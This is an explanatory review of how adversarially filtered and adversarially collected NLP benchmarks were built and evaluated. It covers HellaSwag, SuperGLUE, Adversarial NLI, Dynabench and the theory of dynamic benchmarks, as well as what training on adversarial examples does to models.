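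On the video captions, the filter kept some generated endings that made sense, so people answered only 60% of the questions correctly. Workers replaced these endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%. On the complete test of captions and how-to articles, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. When BERT-Large was fine-tuned on SWAG instead of HellaSwag, it scored only 34.6%, so most of what it had learned from SWAG was of little use on the new test.

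BERT-Large did better than every other model the researchers tried, even though the test was built to defeat it. They also simulated the arrival of a stronger model by filtering the WikiHow questions with the smaller BERT-Base and then testing BERT-Large, which scored 63%. The threefold increase in size helped, but BERT-Large still did not solve the test.

Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models and estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, reaching human-level performance on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of training on a single graphics processor, or over 100,000 years. Algorithms and hardware both improved, and less than four years later OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

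The HellaSwag paper proposed that, once models solved the dataset, researchers should build another in the same format using the best models of the day. But the method needs a language model that writes endings people recognise as wrong. As language models improve, more of their endings make sense, and workers must discard more of them.

Developers still use the original HellaSwag. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that it appears in the technical reports for Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, two language models released in 2025. The paper also warns about grammatical mistakes and nonsensical text in the questions. A mistake in a wrong ending can make a question easier, and a question that a model can answer without the beginning of the scene no longer tests common sense. A newer variant, *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), tests the robustness of models' common-sense reasoning in two languages.

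### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled nine existing datasets. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The best system it tested averaged 70.0. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported 80.5, and by 24 May 2019 the record was 83.9.

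The room left for improvement on GLUE depended on how well people did on the same tasks. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 examples for each task, and the workers averaged 87.1. By early July that year, a new model had reached 88.4, although it beat the workers on only four of the nine tasks.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks in *SuperGLUE* and asked other researchers for new ones. They received about 30 proposals, discarded those with unsuitable licences or formats, and tried the rest on people and BERT. They dropped any task that was too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT, which left eight tasks, including the two from GLUE. This filtering against a model was coarser because it removed whole tasks instead of single questions. They also limited each user to two submissions a day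 and six a month to reduce overfitting to the hidden test answers.

A version of BERT with extra training scored 71.5 on SuperGLUE, nearly 20 points below the human score. Microsoft's DeBERTa closed the gap in about 19 months. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a single model reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and an ensemble led the leaderboard with 90.3 on 6 January 2021.

People still outscored the combined system on five of the eight tasks, so calling its performance superhuman would overstate the result. The system led overall because of MultiRC, a reading test whose questions can have several correct answers. It got every part of a question right 63.7% of the time, against 51.9% for people. Without MultiRC, people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the ranking with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and this put people ahead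 by 88.7 to 87.6.

The human scores are also imprecise. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that some of them come from only 100 questions per task, answered by a majority vote of five workers. People scored about 89% on SuperGLUE's yes-or-no reading questions. With 100 questions, a score of 89% has a standard error of 3.1 points, which is larger than DeBERTa's 1.4-point lead on that task.

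Still, there was little room left to measure further progress. The top GLUE score in 2021 was 90.8, and in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) considered all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated. They added that a system can outscore people on ambiguous questions by learning which answer annotators usually give, while a person reports their own judgement.

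### Are filtered tests fair?

*WinoGrande* (2019) extended filtering beyond generated endings with AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy questions from an existing dataset. AFLite first fine-tunes a model on a small part of the data and uses it to turn every remaining question into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tests each one on the questions left out of its sample. It removes the questions that enough classifiers get right, then repeats the training and testing on the rest. This takes less compute than SWAG's method because AFLite does not have to retrain a large model in every round. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove questions with misleading clues that nobody had identified in advance.

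Bowman and Dahl object that a question isn't good just because a model gets it wrong. If the model used for filtering answers questions about negation well, for example, the filter may remove most of them, and the test will no longer show when another model gets such questions wrong.

Filtering can also favour a model that makes different mistakes from the adversary, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose systems A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and share 60 of their 100 mistakes. If a filter uses A as the adversary and keeps only the questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although they scored the same on the full test. Bowman and Dahl worry that developers could exploit this, for instance by avoiding the adversary's training data so that their model makes different mistakes.

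Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this concern with AFLite. They filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then ranked all 18 on the remaining examples. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, as intended. On MNLI, an inference dataset in GLUE, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about a third.

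Model rankings changed with the choice of adversary. Almost every model dropped several places on the version of the test it had been used to filter, and none rose. HellaSwag had not shown an obvious penalty of this kind for BERT-Large, but no one had built versions of it with 18 different adversaries to compare.

When only very hard questions are left, all the models score close to chance, so a few lucky answers can change their order. Phang and colleagues accept that this may account for much of the instability in the rankings, but it doesn't explain why models consistently fell on the tests they were used to build.

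The filter also favoured questions on which the original annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some would say yes. If many such questions survive, the ranking depends partly on which systems give the majority's answer to them.

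The main argument for filtering is that a question every system gets right adds the same amount to every score, so it can't show which system is better. GLUE left out nearly solved datasets for this reason, and Bowman and Dahl agree that easier tests need more questions. A few thousand questions are usually enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but they estimate that distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The usual formula for the standard error gives a factor closer to 12, because scores near 100% vary less.

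Deleting easy questions makes a comparison more reliable only if the money saved is used to write more hard ones. Suppose two systems take a test of 10,000 questions, both get the same 9,000 right, and one gets 30 more of the rest right than the other. Removing the 9,000 increases the gap from 0.3 to 3 percentage points, but the evidence that one system is better stays the same.

The argument also applies only to questions that every system gets right, whereas AFLite removes questions that are easy for one adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which should spread the penalty more evenly. This would take more resources and would not solve the problem of disputed answers, because filtering with every adversary they tried favoured questions with such answers. For those questions, they suggest collecting more human answers and scoring systems on how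 well they predict the way those answers split.

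## Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

In adversarial data collection, people write new questions to fool a live model and can change tactics when one fails. Adversarial filtering, by comparison, can only choose among existing questions. Researchers at the University of North Carolina and Facebook used adversarial data collection to build Adversarial NLI, a test of natural language inference that they hoped to renew indefinitely. Facebook and several universities then built Dynabench, a website for applying the same method to other tasks.

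### Fooling a live model

Each example in Adversarial NLI pairs a passage with a sentence. The label is entailment if the sentence follows from the passage, contradiction if it conflicts with the passage, and neutral otherwise.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk and collected the data in rounds, each with four steps:

1. A writer reads a passage and a target label, then writes a sentence that deserves the label but might fool the model.
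2. The model answers at once, and the writer sees how probable it finds each label. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, two other workers check the label, and a third breaks any tie. The team discards the example if the writer and the checkers still disagree.
4. The team trains a new model on the collected examples and older datasets, and the next round begins against that model.

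One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch and was escorted off while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was entailment, and the writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model labeled the sentence neutral, but both checkers agreed with the writer, who guessed that the word "believed" had made the sentence look uncertain.

The test sets contain only model errors that checkers confirmed. The training sets also include sentences that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked. Some workers wrote only for the test sets, so that the researchers could see whether models had merely learned the habits of particular writers. Models scored 3 to 5 points lower on these workers' sentences, a difference that Nie and colleagues considered negligible.

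### Three rounds

Writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, in the later rounds. In those later rounds, the program picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

| Round | Model attacked | Passages | Training examples | Test examples | Confirmed error rate (%) | Average tries |
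|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

The confirmed error rate is the percentage of all examples that the model got wrong and checkers approved. It more than halved after the first round, but the team had changed both the model and the number of tries, so the drop does not measure how much the new training data helped. In a fairer comparison, limited to the Wikipedia passages in rounds 2 and 3, the rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%.

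The writers also changed their methods. In the first two rounds, over 30% of the examples that an expert analysed depended on numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates. In the third round, well under 20% did, while more relied on word meanings or ordinary logic.

Nie and colleagues then trained several models on all three rounds plus older inference data. The table compares the models' accuracy on each round's test set with their accuracy on MNLI, a non-adversarial inference dataset in GLUE. Guessing would score 33% on each round's test set.

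| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet, another language model of the time | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa without the passages | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

The tests were hard, but the last row shows that on rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa did almost as well when it saw only the writer's sentence as when it also saw the passage. To rule out poor training data as the cause, the researchers trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone, and it still scored about 86% on MNLI. They concluded that the test questions were so difficult that reading the passage hardly helped.

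RoBERTa still beat guessing by 9 to 17 points when it saw only the writers' sentences and not the passages, so the writers had left clues in their wording. A similar model trained only on the sentences from older datasets scored no better than chance on the new examples, so writing against a live model had made the old clues useless.

The tests were also hardest for the model the writers were trying to fool, as Phang and colleagues found with filtered tests. After training on the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4% on round 3 and RoBERTa only 20.4%, although RoBERTa was almost five points better on MNLI. But BERT's score was still at chance level, so the writers had also found weaknesses that the two models shared.

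### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the website with four tasks. The inference task continued Adversarial NLI with a fourth round, in which writers attacked two different types of model at once. In the question-answering task, a writer asked a question about a Wikipedia passage and marked the answer. The model counted as fooled if its answer shared too few words with the marked one.

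The sentiment task was to classify a text as positive, negative or neutral, a problem many researchers considered solved. Some writers started from a blank page, while others edited a sentence from a real review, which produced more varied sentences. In the fourth task, trained analysts wrote statements to fool a hate-speech classifier.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate (%) |
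|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24 |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74 |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90 |

The validated model error rate, like Adversarial NLI's confirmed error rate, is the number of errors that people confirmed divided by the total number of examples. Kiela and colleagues took the high rates as clear evidence that language processing was "far from solved".

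The rate depends on the writers as much as on the model. Better pay, more practice or a more helpful interface can raise it even if the model stays the same. Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates for different tasks are not necessarily comparable, because the models and interfaces differ.

The published figures can be hard to reconcile even for one task. Nie and colleagues reported a confirmed error rate of 9.5% over the first three rounds of the inference task, but the Dynabench table gives 33.24%. The table covers only about 1,000 more examples than those rounds, too few to explain the difference, so the two papers must have counted errors or examples differently.

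### Objections to a changing test

People trying to fool a model may write sentences that nobody would otherwise write. Kiela and colleagues accept this risk and recommend also testing models on ordinary data. They also suggest starting from natural text, as the sentiment task did. They are cautious about training on adversarial examples and advise mixing them with ordinary ones.

Writers might also concentrate on the latest model's weak spot, and the next model might then fix it but lose an earlier ability. Kiela and colleagues therefore want every model tested on all earlier rounds, perhaps with more weight on recent ones, much as programmers keep old software tests when they add new ones. To make the questions less dependent on one model, they propose writing questions to fool several types of model at once. They admit that this cannot guarantee a fair test of future models.

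Another objection is that nobody can compare results if the test keeps changing. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers already accept this, since their yearly competition uses new texts and nobody treats scores from different years as equivalent. But that only limits what people can conclude from the scores. A better solution is to keep earlier models and test them on each new round.

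*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added cloud-based model evaluation to Dynabench. Developers upload a model instead of reporting a score, and the platform runs it, so an old model and a new one can be compared on the same new test. The comparison is still biased if writers wrote that test to fool one of the two models, as RoBERTa's results show.

The higher cost of adversarial collection is harder to avoid. The datasets' creators told Kiela and colleagues that writing and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI (an older inference dataset), $0.64 for MNLI and about $1 for Adversarial NLI. As models improve, more attempts to fool them fail, so each confirmed error costs more. Kiela and colleagues were betting that the examples would stay useful long enough to justify the price.

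### What became of the platform and the test

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, replaced this with a short configuration file that specifies what people enter and what a model should return. The website then generates the pages for writers and checkers and sets up the scoring. By April 2022, Dynabench had 24 tasks, including private ones, and 5,595 workers had contributed to 559,229 examples.

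Those tasks had gone through only 38 rounds of data collection, or about 1.6 each. Some were never meant to collect data. For example, a translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used Dynabench to run and rank models but did not collect data there. Much of the platform's use was as a shared scoring service rather than as a source of continually renewed tests.

Facebook later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry body that produces widely used hardware speed tests. By May 2024, Facebook Research's *dynabench* repository had a notice pointing contributors to a new repository. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform for testing datasets and training methods as well as models.

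Adversarial NLI stayed difficult for longer than SuperGLUE. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, scored barely above chance. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on 1,200 development questions from round 3. Even with solved examples in the prompt, none scored above 70%. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, did best in its family.

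These were base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Far stronger systems have appeared since, so the 70% cannot be used to estimate what the best models of 2026 would score.

To check for contamination, Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models and searched their training data for passages from the tests. They found no convincing evidence that the overlap had raised scores. Nearly every Adversarial NLI question shared at least one short run of text with the training data. They suspect this is because the passages came from public sources.

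Developers had meanwhile stopped using Adversarial NLI. Madaan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 paper was the only major language-model release paper to report a score on any inference benchmark, even though the models they tested could still improve by at least 30 points on Adversarial NLI.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Dynabench's creators hoped each round would produce better models as well as a harder test. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether this could continue indefinitely. In their setup, developers train a classifier on ordinary data. Annotators then find its mistakes, which the organiser mixes with the ordinary data in equal parts. Developers train a second classifier on the mixture, annotators find the new classifier's mistakes, and so on. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each question.

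If developers could train perfectly on whatever data they received, three rounds would be enough to make the classifiers' majority vote always right. The second classifier would repeat none of the first one's mistakes, and the third would repeat none from either, so no two would be wrong on the same question.

Real training leaves some errors. Let ε be the largest error rate that a classifier may have on its own training mixture, and let E₀, E₁ and E₂ be the sets of questions that the three classifiers get wrong. P(E₀) is the share of all questions in E₀, and P(E₁ | E₀) is the share of the first classifier's mistakes that the second one repeats. If the ordinary data represent the questions people care about, then

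- P(E₀) ≤ ε
- ½P(E₁) + ½P(E₁ | E₀) ≤ ε
- ⅓P(E₂) + ⅓P(E₂ | E₀) + ⅓P(E₂ | E₁) ≤ ε

From the second line, P(E₁ | E₀) is at most 2ε. The first two classifiers therefore share mistakes on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all questions. The same reasoning gives a bound of 3ε² for the first and third classifiers, and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² for the second and third. A majority vote fails only where at least two of the three are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

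With ε = 5%, the bound is 2.75%, an improvement on 5%. If the ordinary data are unrepresentative, the bound grows by 8εd, where d measures how far the data differ from the questions people care about.

More rounds may not help much, because the classifiers can all make a few of the same mistakes without exceeding their permitted error rate. For example, with a million questions and an ε of 5%, each classifier could get 25,000 questions wrong, of which 625 are the same every time and the other 24,375 are new.

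The 625 stubborn questions make up only 2.5% of the mistakes annotators collect from a classifier. The next classifier can get all 625 wrong again and still have an error rate of 2.5% on each earlier collection of mistakes. It also gets 2.5% of the ordinary data wrong, so its error rate on the whole mixture is 2.5%, below the permitted 5%. Every classifier votes for the wrong answer on those 625 questions, and adding more classifiers trained in the same way does not change the result.

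This example works for about 40 rounds, then runs out of new mistakes. Shirali and colleagues give a more general construction for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data or votes. In the worst case, the final error rate is still at least ε²/8.

Rounds after the third might still reduce the error considerably. With ε = 5%, the guarantee after three rounds is 2.75%, while ε²/8 is about 0.03%. The theorem shows that further rounds cannot be relied on to get the error below the order of ε², but this worst case need not occur in practice.

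Shirali and colleagues looked for the problem in simulations with CIFAR-10 photographs and SNLI sentence pairs. They kept only examples that a small neural network had classified correctly, so that a perfect solution was possible. They trained a sequence of similar networks, giving more weight to earlier mistakes each time. The error of the networks' majority vote levelled off above zero on both datasets. Runs that resembled the theoretical worst case early on tended to end with higher error. The simulations show that the stall can arise in ordinary training, but they used small networks and no human writers, so they do not measure how often it would affect a project like Adversarial NLI.

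### Label noise

Some questions have no reliable answer, and annotators who search for a model's mistakes will keep finding them. Suppose each question has two possible labels, and 10% of questions are noisy, meaning their label is random. Any classifier gets about half of the noisy questions wrong, or 5% of all questions. If it also gets 2% of all questions wrong for other reasons, 5 out of every 7 mistakes the annotators find, or 71%, will come from noisy questions. Mixing these mistakes with an equal amount of the original data raises the noisy share from 10% to about 41% in a single round.

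Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the noisy share δ is larger than ε, noisy questions make up at least a constant fraction of the training mixture for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Classifiers trained on the mixture may then do unexpectedly badly on questions that have clear answers.

Adversarial NLI's checkers are a defence that this theory does not include, and the results suggest they were needed. In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but checkers confirmed errors on only 18.3% of all examples, so about 38% of the apparent errors went unconfirmed. In rounds 2 and 3, about half did. An expert who examined 500 examples from each round's development set still found 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

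Checking a label with two or three people does not always settle it. Madaan and colleagues studied 40 MNLI questions on which the largest Llama model's answer did not match the label, and found all of them at least somewhat open to interpretation. They also used an earlier dataset with 100 human labels per question. The majority choice differed from the original label on 32% of its MNLI questions, though these seem to be harder than average.

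### A nested design

Shirali and colleagues also propose a way past the ε² barrier. The organiser runs three rounds as before and combines the three classifiers by majority vote. Annotators then look for the combined classifier's mistakes, which the organiser adds to the data before running another three rounds. The organiser then does the same a third time. The final answer is the vote of the three combined classifiers.

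The improvement comes from having annotators attack the vote instead of the latest classifier. In the example with a million questions, the 625 stubborn ones were hard to find among 25,000 mistakes. The combined classifier gets only those 625 wrong, so every mistake annotators find would now be one of them.

If the ordinary data are sufficiently representative, the nested design reduces the error to the order of ε³. The first combined classifier has an error of order ε², and the second can repeat a fraction of order ε of the first one's mistakes. This gives ε² × ε = ε³, rather than the ε⁴ that squaring ε² would give. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error is at least ε³/2 in the worst case.

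The two-level design requires nine classifiers and nine rounds of annotation. The rounds have to run one after another because annotators working separately might find the same mistakes. A third level would take 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20 rounds.

### How well the assumptions fit

The theory assumes that annotators find a representative sample of a model's mistakes. Real annotators find the mistakes they happen to think of, as their early preference for dates and ages in Adversarial NLI shows. Shirali and colleagues argue that this generous assumption strengthens their negative result, since real annotation should work less well. This may not hold for annotators with a good strategy. If they could see every earlier model's answers, they could target the questions that all of those models got wrong.

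The theory also combines models by vote, which real projects rarely do. Nie and colleagues instead trained a new model on the accumulated data after each round. The 11ε² guarantee applies only to the vote, and there is no similar guarantee for the latest model.

Even with a vote, the guarantee would have been useless for Adversarial NLI. Its bound, 11ε², is lower than ε only when ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa had an error rate of 9% on MNLI, 26% on round 1, 51% on round 2 and 56% on round 3. Its error rate on an equal mixture of the four is about 35%, which puts 11ε² over 100%.

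The assumption that ε stays the same is realistic for a few rounds with one type of model, but not over several years. Models have improved greatly since 2019 for reasons unrelated to Dynabench, and a lower ε also lowers the barrier. The theory therefore describes what repeated data collection can add when developers' methods stay the same.

It also measures success by the final classifier's accuracy, whereas a benchmark is mainly meant to compare systems. A new round can still distinguish between two models even when training on its data no longer produces a better model.

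## Question-answering experiments on adversarial data as training data

Adversarial NLI and Dynabench used the examples that fooled one model both to test the next model and to train it. Training on them makes sense if a model learns most from its own mistakes. But questions chosen because one model failed on them are an unusual sample, and a model trained on them may get too little practice with ordinary questions. Researchers have studied the effects of such training mostly with reading tests, in which a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage.

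### Adversaries of increasing strength

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) started from SQuAD, a popular reading test based on Wikipedia. Workers wrote one set of questions against each of three models: BiDAF (which predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa. Each set had 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, all of which the model it was written against had answered incorrectly.

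The main measure was F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the marked answer is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", it scores 80 out of 100. A score above 40 counted as a win for the model. Workers beat BiDAF on 59% of their attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%.

The team then trained all three models on each set in turn, and on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores. Natural Questions, in the last column, consists of questions that people typed into Google.

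| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD test | Test against BiDAF | Test against BERT | Test against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Questions written against BiDAF, by far the weakest of the three models, helped RoBERTa on its hardest questions almost as much as questions written against RoBERTa did. Adversarial questions can therefore stay useful for training after the model they targeted is obsolete. They lose their value as a test sooner. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the BiDAF test, close to the human score of 78.5.

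Some of the difficulty was specific to one copy of a model. The original BERT answered none of the questions written against it correctly, but a copy the team retrained on the same data with a different random seed answered about 19% of them exactly right.

The SQuAD column shows that RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions when the adversary used to collect its training data was stronger. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a strong adversary pushes writers further away from the questions people usually ask. In a sample of SQuAD questions, the passage stated 57% of the answers almost word for word, compared with 8% for the questions written against BiDAF. They also suggest that a model may learn poorly from data designed to beat it. BiDAF did, scoring 20.9 on SQuAD after training on questions written against it, compared with 54.3 after ordinary training.

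Adding the full SQuAD training set to the adversarial questions removed the drop in SQuAD score. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on SQuAD, about the same as when trained on SQuAD alone, and its score on the questions written to fool it rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

However, the ordinary questions in these comparisons came from an older project with different workers. Some of the differences may therefore be due to who wrote the questions rather than the presence of an adversary.

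### A randomised study

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed this problem by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar language model, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups wrote five questions per passage, drawing on the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Every worker earned a base rate of $0.75 per passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The 741 workers wrote over 150,000 questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

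The researchers built their training sets to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. If, for example, two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, those two went into a "fooled" set. The researchers also picked two of the same five at random for an "attempted" set, and two of the five that the third group had written about that passage for a "standard" set. The three sets covered the same passages and had the same number of questions, about 11,300 each. The sets for ELECTRA were built the same way and had about 14,600 questions each.

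They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set and tested them on the *Beat the AI* questions and on 12 outside datasets from the 2019 MRQA competition. The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa trained on the sets built around BERT.

| Test | Fooled | Attempted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 71.2 | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| Standard questions | 84.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
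| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP (MRQA) | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| NewsQA (MRQA) | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| SearchQA (MRQA) | 21.5 | 23.6 | 33.0 |
| Average of the 11 MRQA datasets other than DROP | 51.3 | 56.0 | 59.2 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests and usually hurt on others. It helped on DROP, whose creators also collected it with a model in the loop. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 outside datasets when trained on standard questions rather than adversarial ones, and on six of those nine its exact-match score was over 10 percentage points higher. The benefits of adversarial questions were also less reliable when they were written against ELECTRA. Training on those questions did not improve ELECTRA's own performance on the *Beat the AI* tests.

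Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. The adversarial tests fit that conclusion, because training on questions written to fool a model worked about as well as training only on those that succeeded. But on the 11 outside datasets other than DROP, RoBERTa lost about 3 points when its training questions came from people trying to fool a model, and almost 5 more when the researchers kept only the successful attempts. Much of the harm therefore came from discarding the questions the model had answered correctly.

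Mixing in ordinary data did not fully solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 60.0 on the same 11 datasets when trained on only the researchers' initial 23,100 ordinary questions. Adding the fooled set lowered this to 55.9, while adding the standard set raised it to 62.1. Adding the fooled set made almost no difference on new questions from the same source as the ordinary ones. This may explain why mixing looked so effective in *Beat the AI*, where the ordinary training and test questions both came from SQuAD.

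### How the questions differed

Because chance decided who wrote for which group, the differences between the questions are due to the adversary. Writers facing BERT asked fewer questions about people and dates, presumably because they noticed that BERT was good at them. Among 1,130 questions from each set, the number that began with a given word was:

| First word | Fooled | Attempted | Standard |
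|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Writers avoided "when" questions, and keeping only the questions that fooled the model halved the number that remained. A model trained on the resulting set would therefore see a third as many "when" questions as one trained on the standard set.

Questions that required numerical reasoning were more common when writers were trying to fool BERT. They made up 18 of 100 attempts and 11 of 100 questions that succeeded, compared with 7 of 100 standard questions. Writers trying to fool ELECTRA also avoided dates but asked no more numerical questions than the standard group. Some writers used tricks. One asked for the number in the passage that was one digit less than the largest, despite instructions not to ask about the passage as a piece of text.

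Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question to edit, much as Dynabench's sentiment task did with reviews.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The randomised study collected its data against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when adversarial data collection continues for many rounds. They returned to natural language inference, with two labels for whether or not a sentence follows from a passage. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten paragraphs from old books.

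Three groups of workers each wrote 550 sentences per round. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other workers checked each label. About 7,000 sentences per group remained, and the researchers trained on all of them, whether or not they had fooled the model.

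For the final test, researchers wrote 979 sentences about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. Their benefit then levelled off, while adversarial sentences kept improving accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written to fool the changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. In Shirali and colleagues' theory, progress can stall after three rounds, but in this experiment it continued until about the twentieth.

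The adversarial sentences were more varied and contained fewer of the clues to the label that are common in inference datasets. A classifier given the sentences without the paragraphs got 69.7% of the labels right, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary sentences. Training on the adversarial data also helped a different model, ALBERT, although the advantage over ordinary data shrank to 16% fewer errors.

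Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much to collect as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that they were still better value, because collecting more ordinary sentences eventually added little.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The gain in the 20-round study was on the ten paragraphs its models had trained on. Models trained on the three groups' data had about the same accuracy as each other on MNLI and HANS, another inference test, and about the same as the RoBERTa model from before the experiment. Neither study found that training on adversarial data generally improved performance on ordinary data from other sources.

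The number of rounds explains part of the remaining difference. Ordinary data was also ahead early in the 20-round study, so a shorter version would have produced the same result as Kaushik and colleagues found. But continual retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because by the end even sentences written against the fixed model were better training data than ordinary ones.

The number of examples per passage probably matters as well. The sets built around BERT had about 3.3 training questions per passage, while the 20-round study had about 700 sentences per paragraph. When a paragraph already has dozens of sentences, a writer is likely to repeat earlier ones, but has to find something new if the sentence must fool a model that already handles the obvious ones. In a dataset with thousands of passages, each new passage brings its own variety, so writing against a model adds less.

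Wallace and colleagues also kept the failed attempts, so their data resembles the attempted set more than the fooled set. They also checked questions more strictly than the randomised study, which had workers check only about a fifth of its questions, so wrongly marked answers would have accumulated in its fooled set. Neither study varied rounds, passages and checking separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

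### Tests and training material have different requirements

An adversarial test does not need a realistic mix of questions. Suppose 30% of the questions tenants ask about their leases are about dates, and the current model answers nearly all of these correctly. Writers trying to fool the model will soon stop asking about dates. Their questions still make a good test of its remaining weaknesses, as long as nobody mistakes the score for the share of tenants the model would help. But if a developer trained the next model only on these questions, it would get almost no training on 30% of what tenants ask.

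Adversarial questions remain useful as tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models, including the largest, did substantially worse on adversarial question-answering sets, one of them from Dynabench, than on SQuAD. People also find such questions harder, so this gap does not show that the models have unusual weaknesses. In *Beat the AI*, human scores fell from 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF to 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

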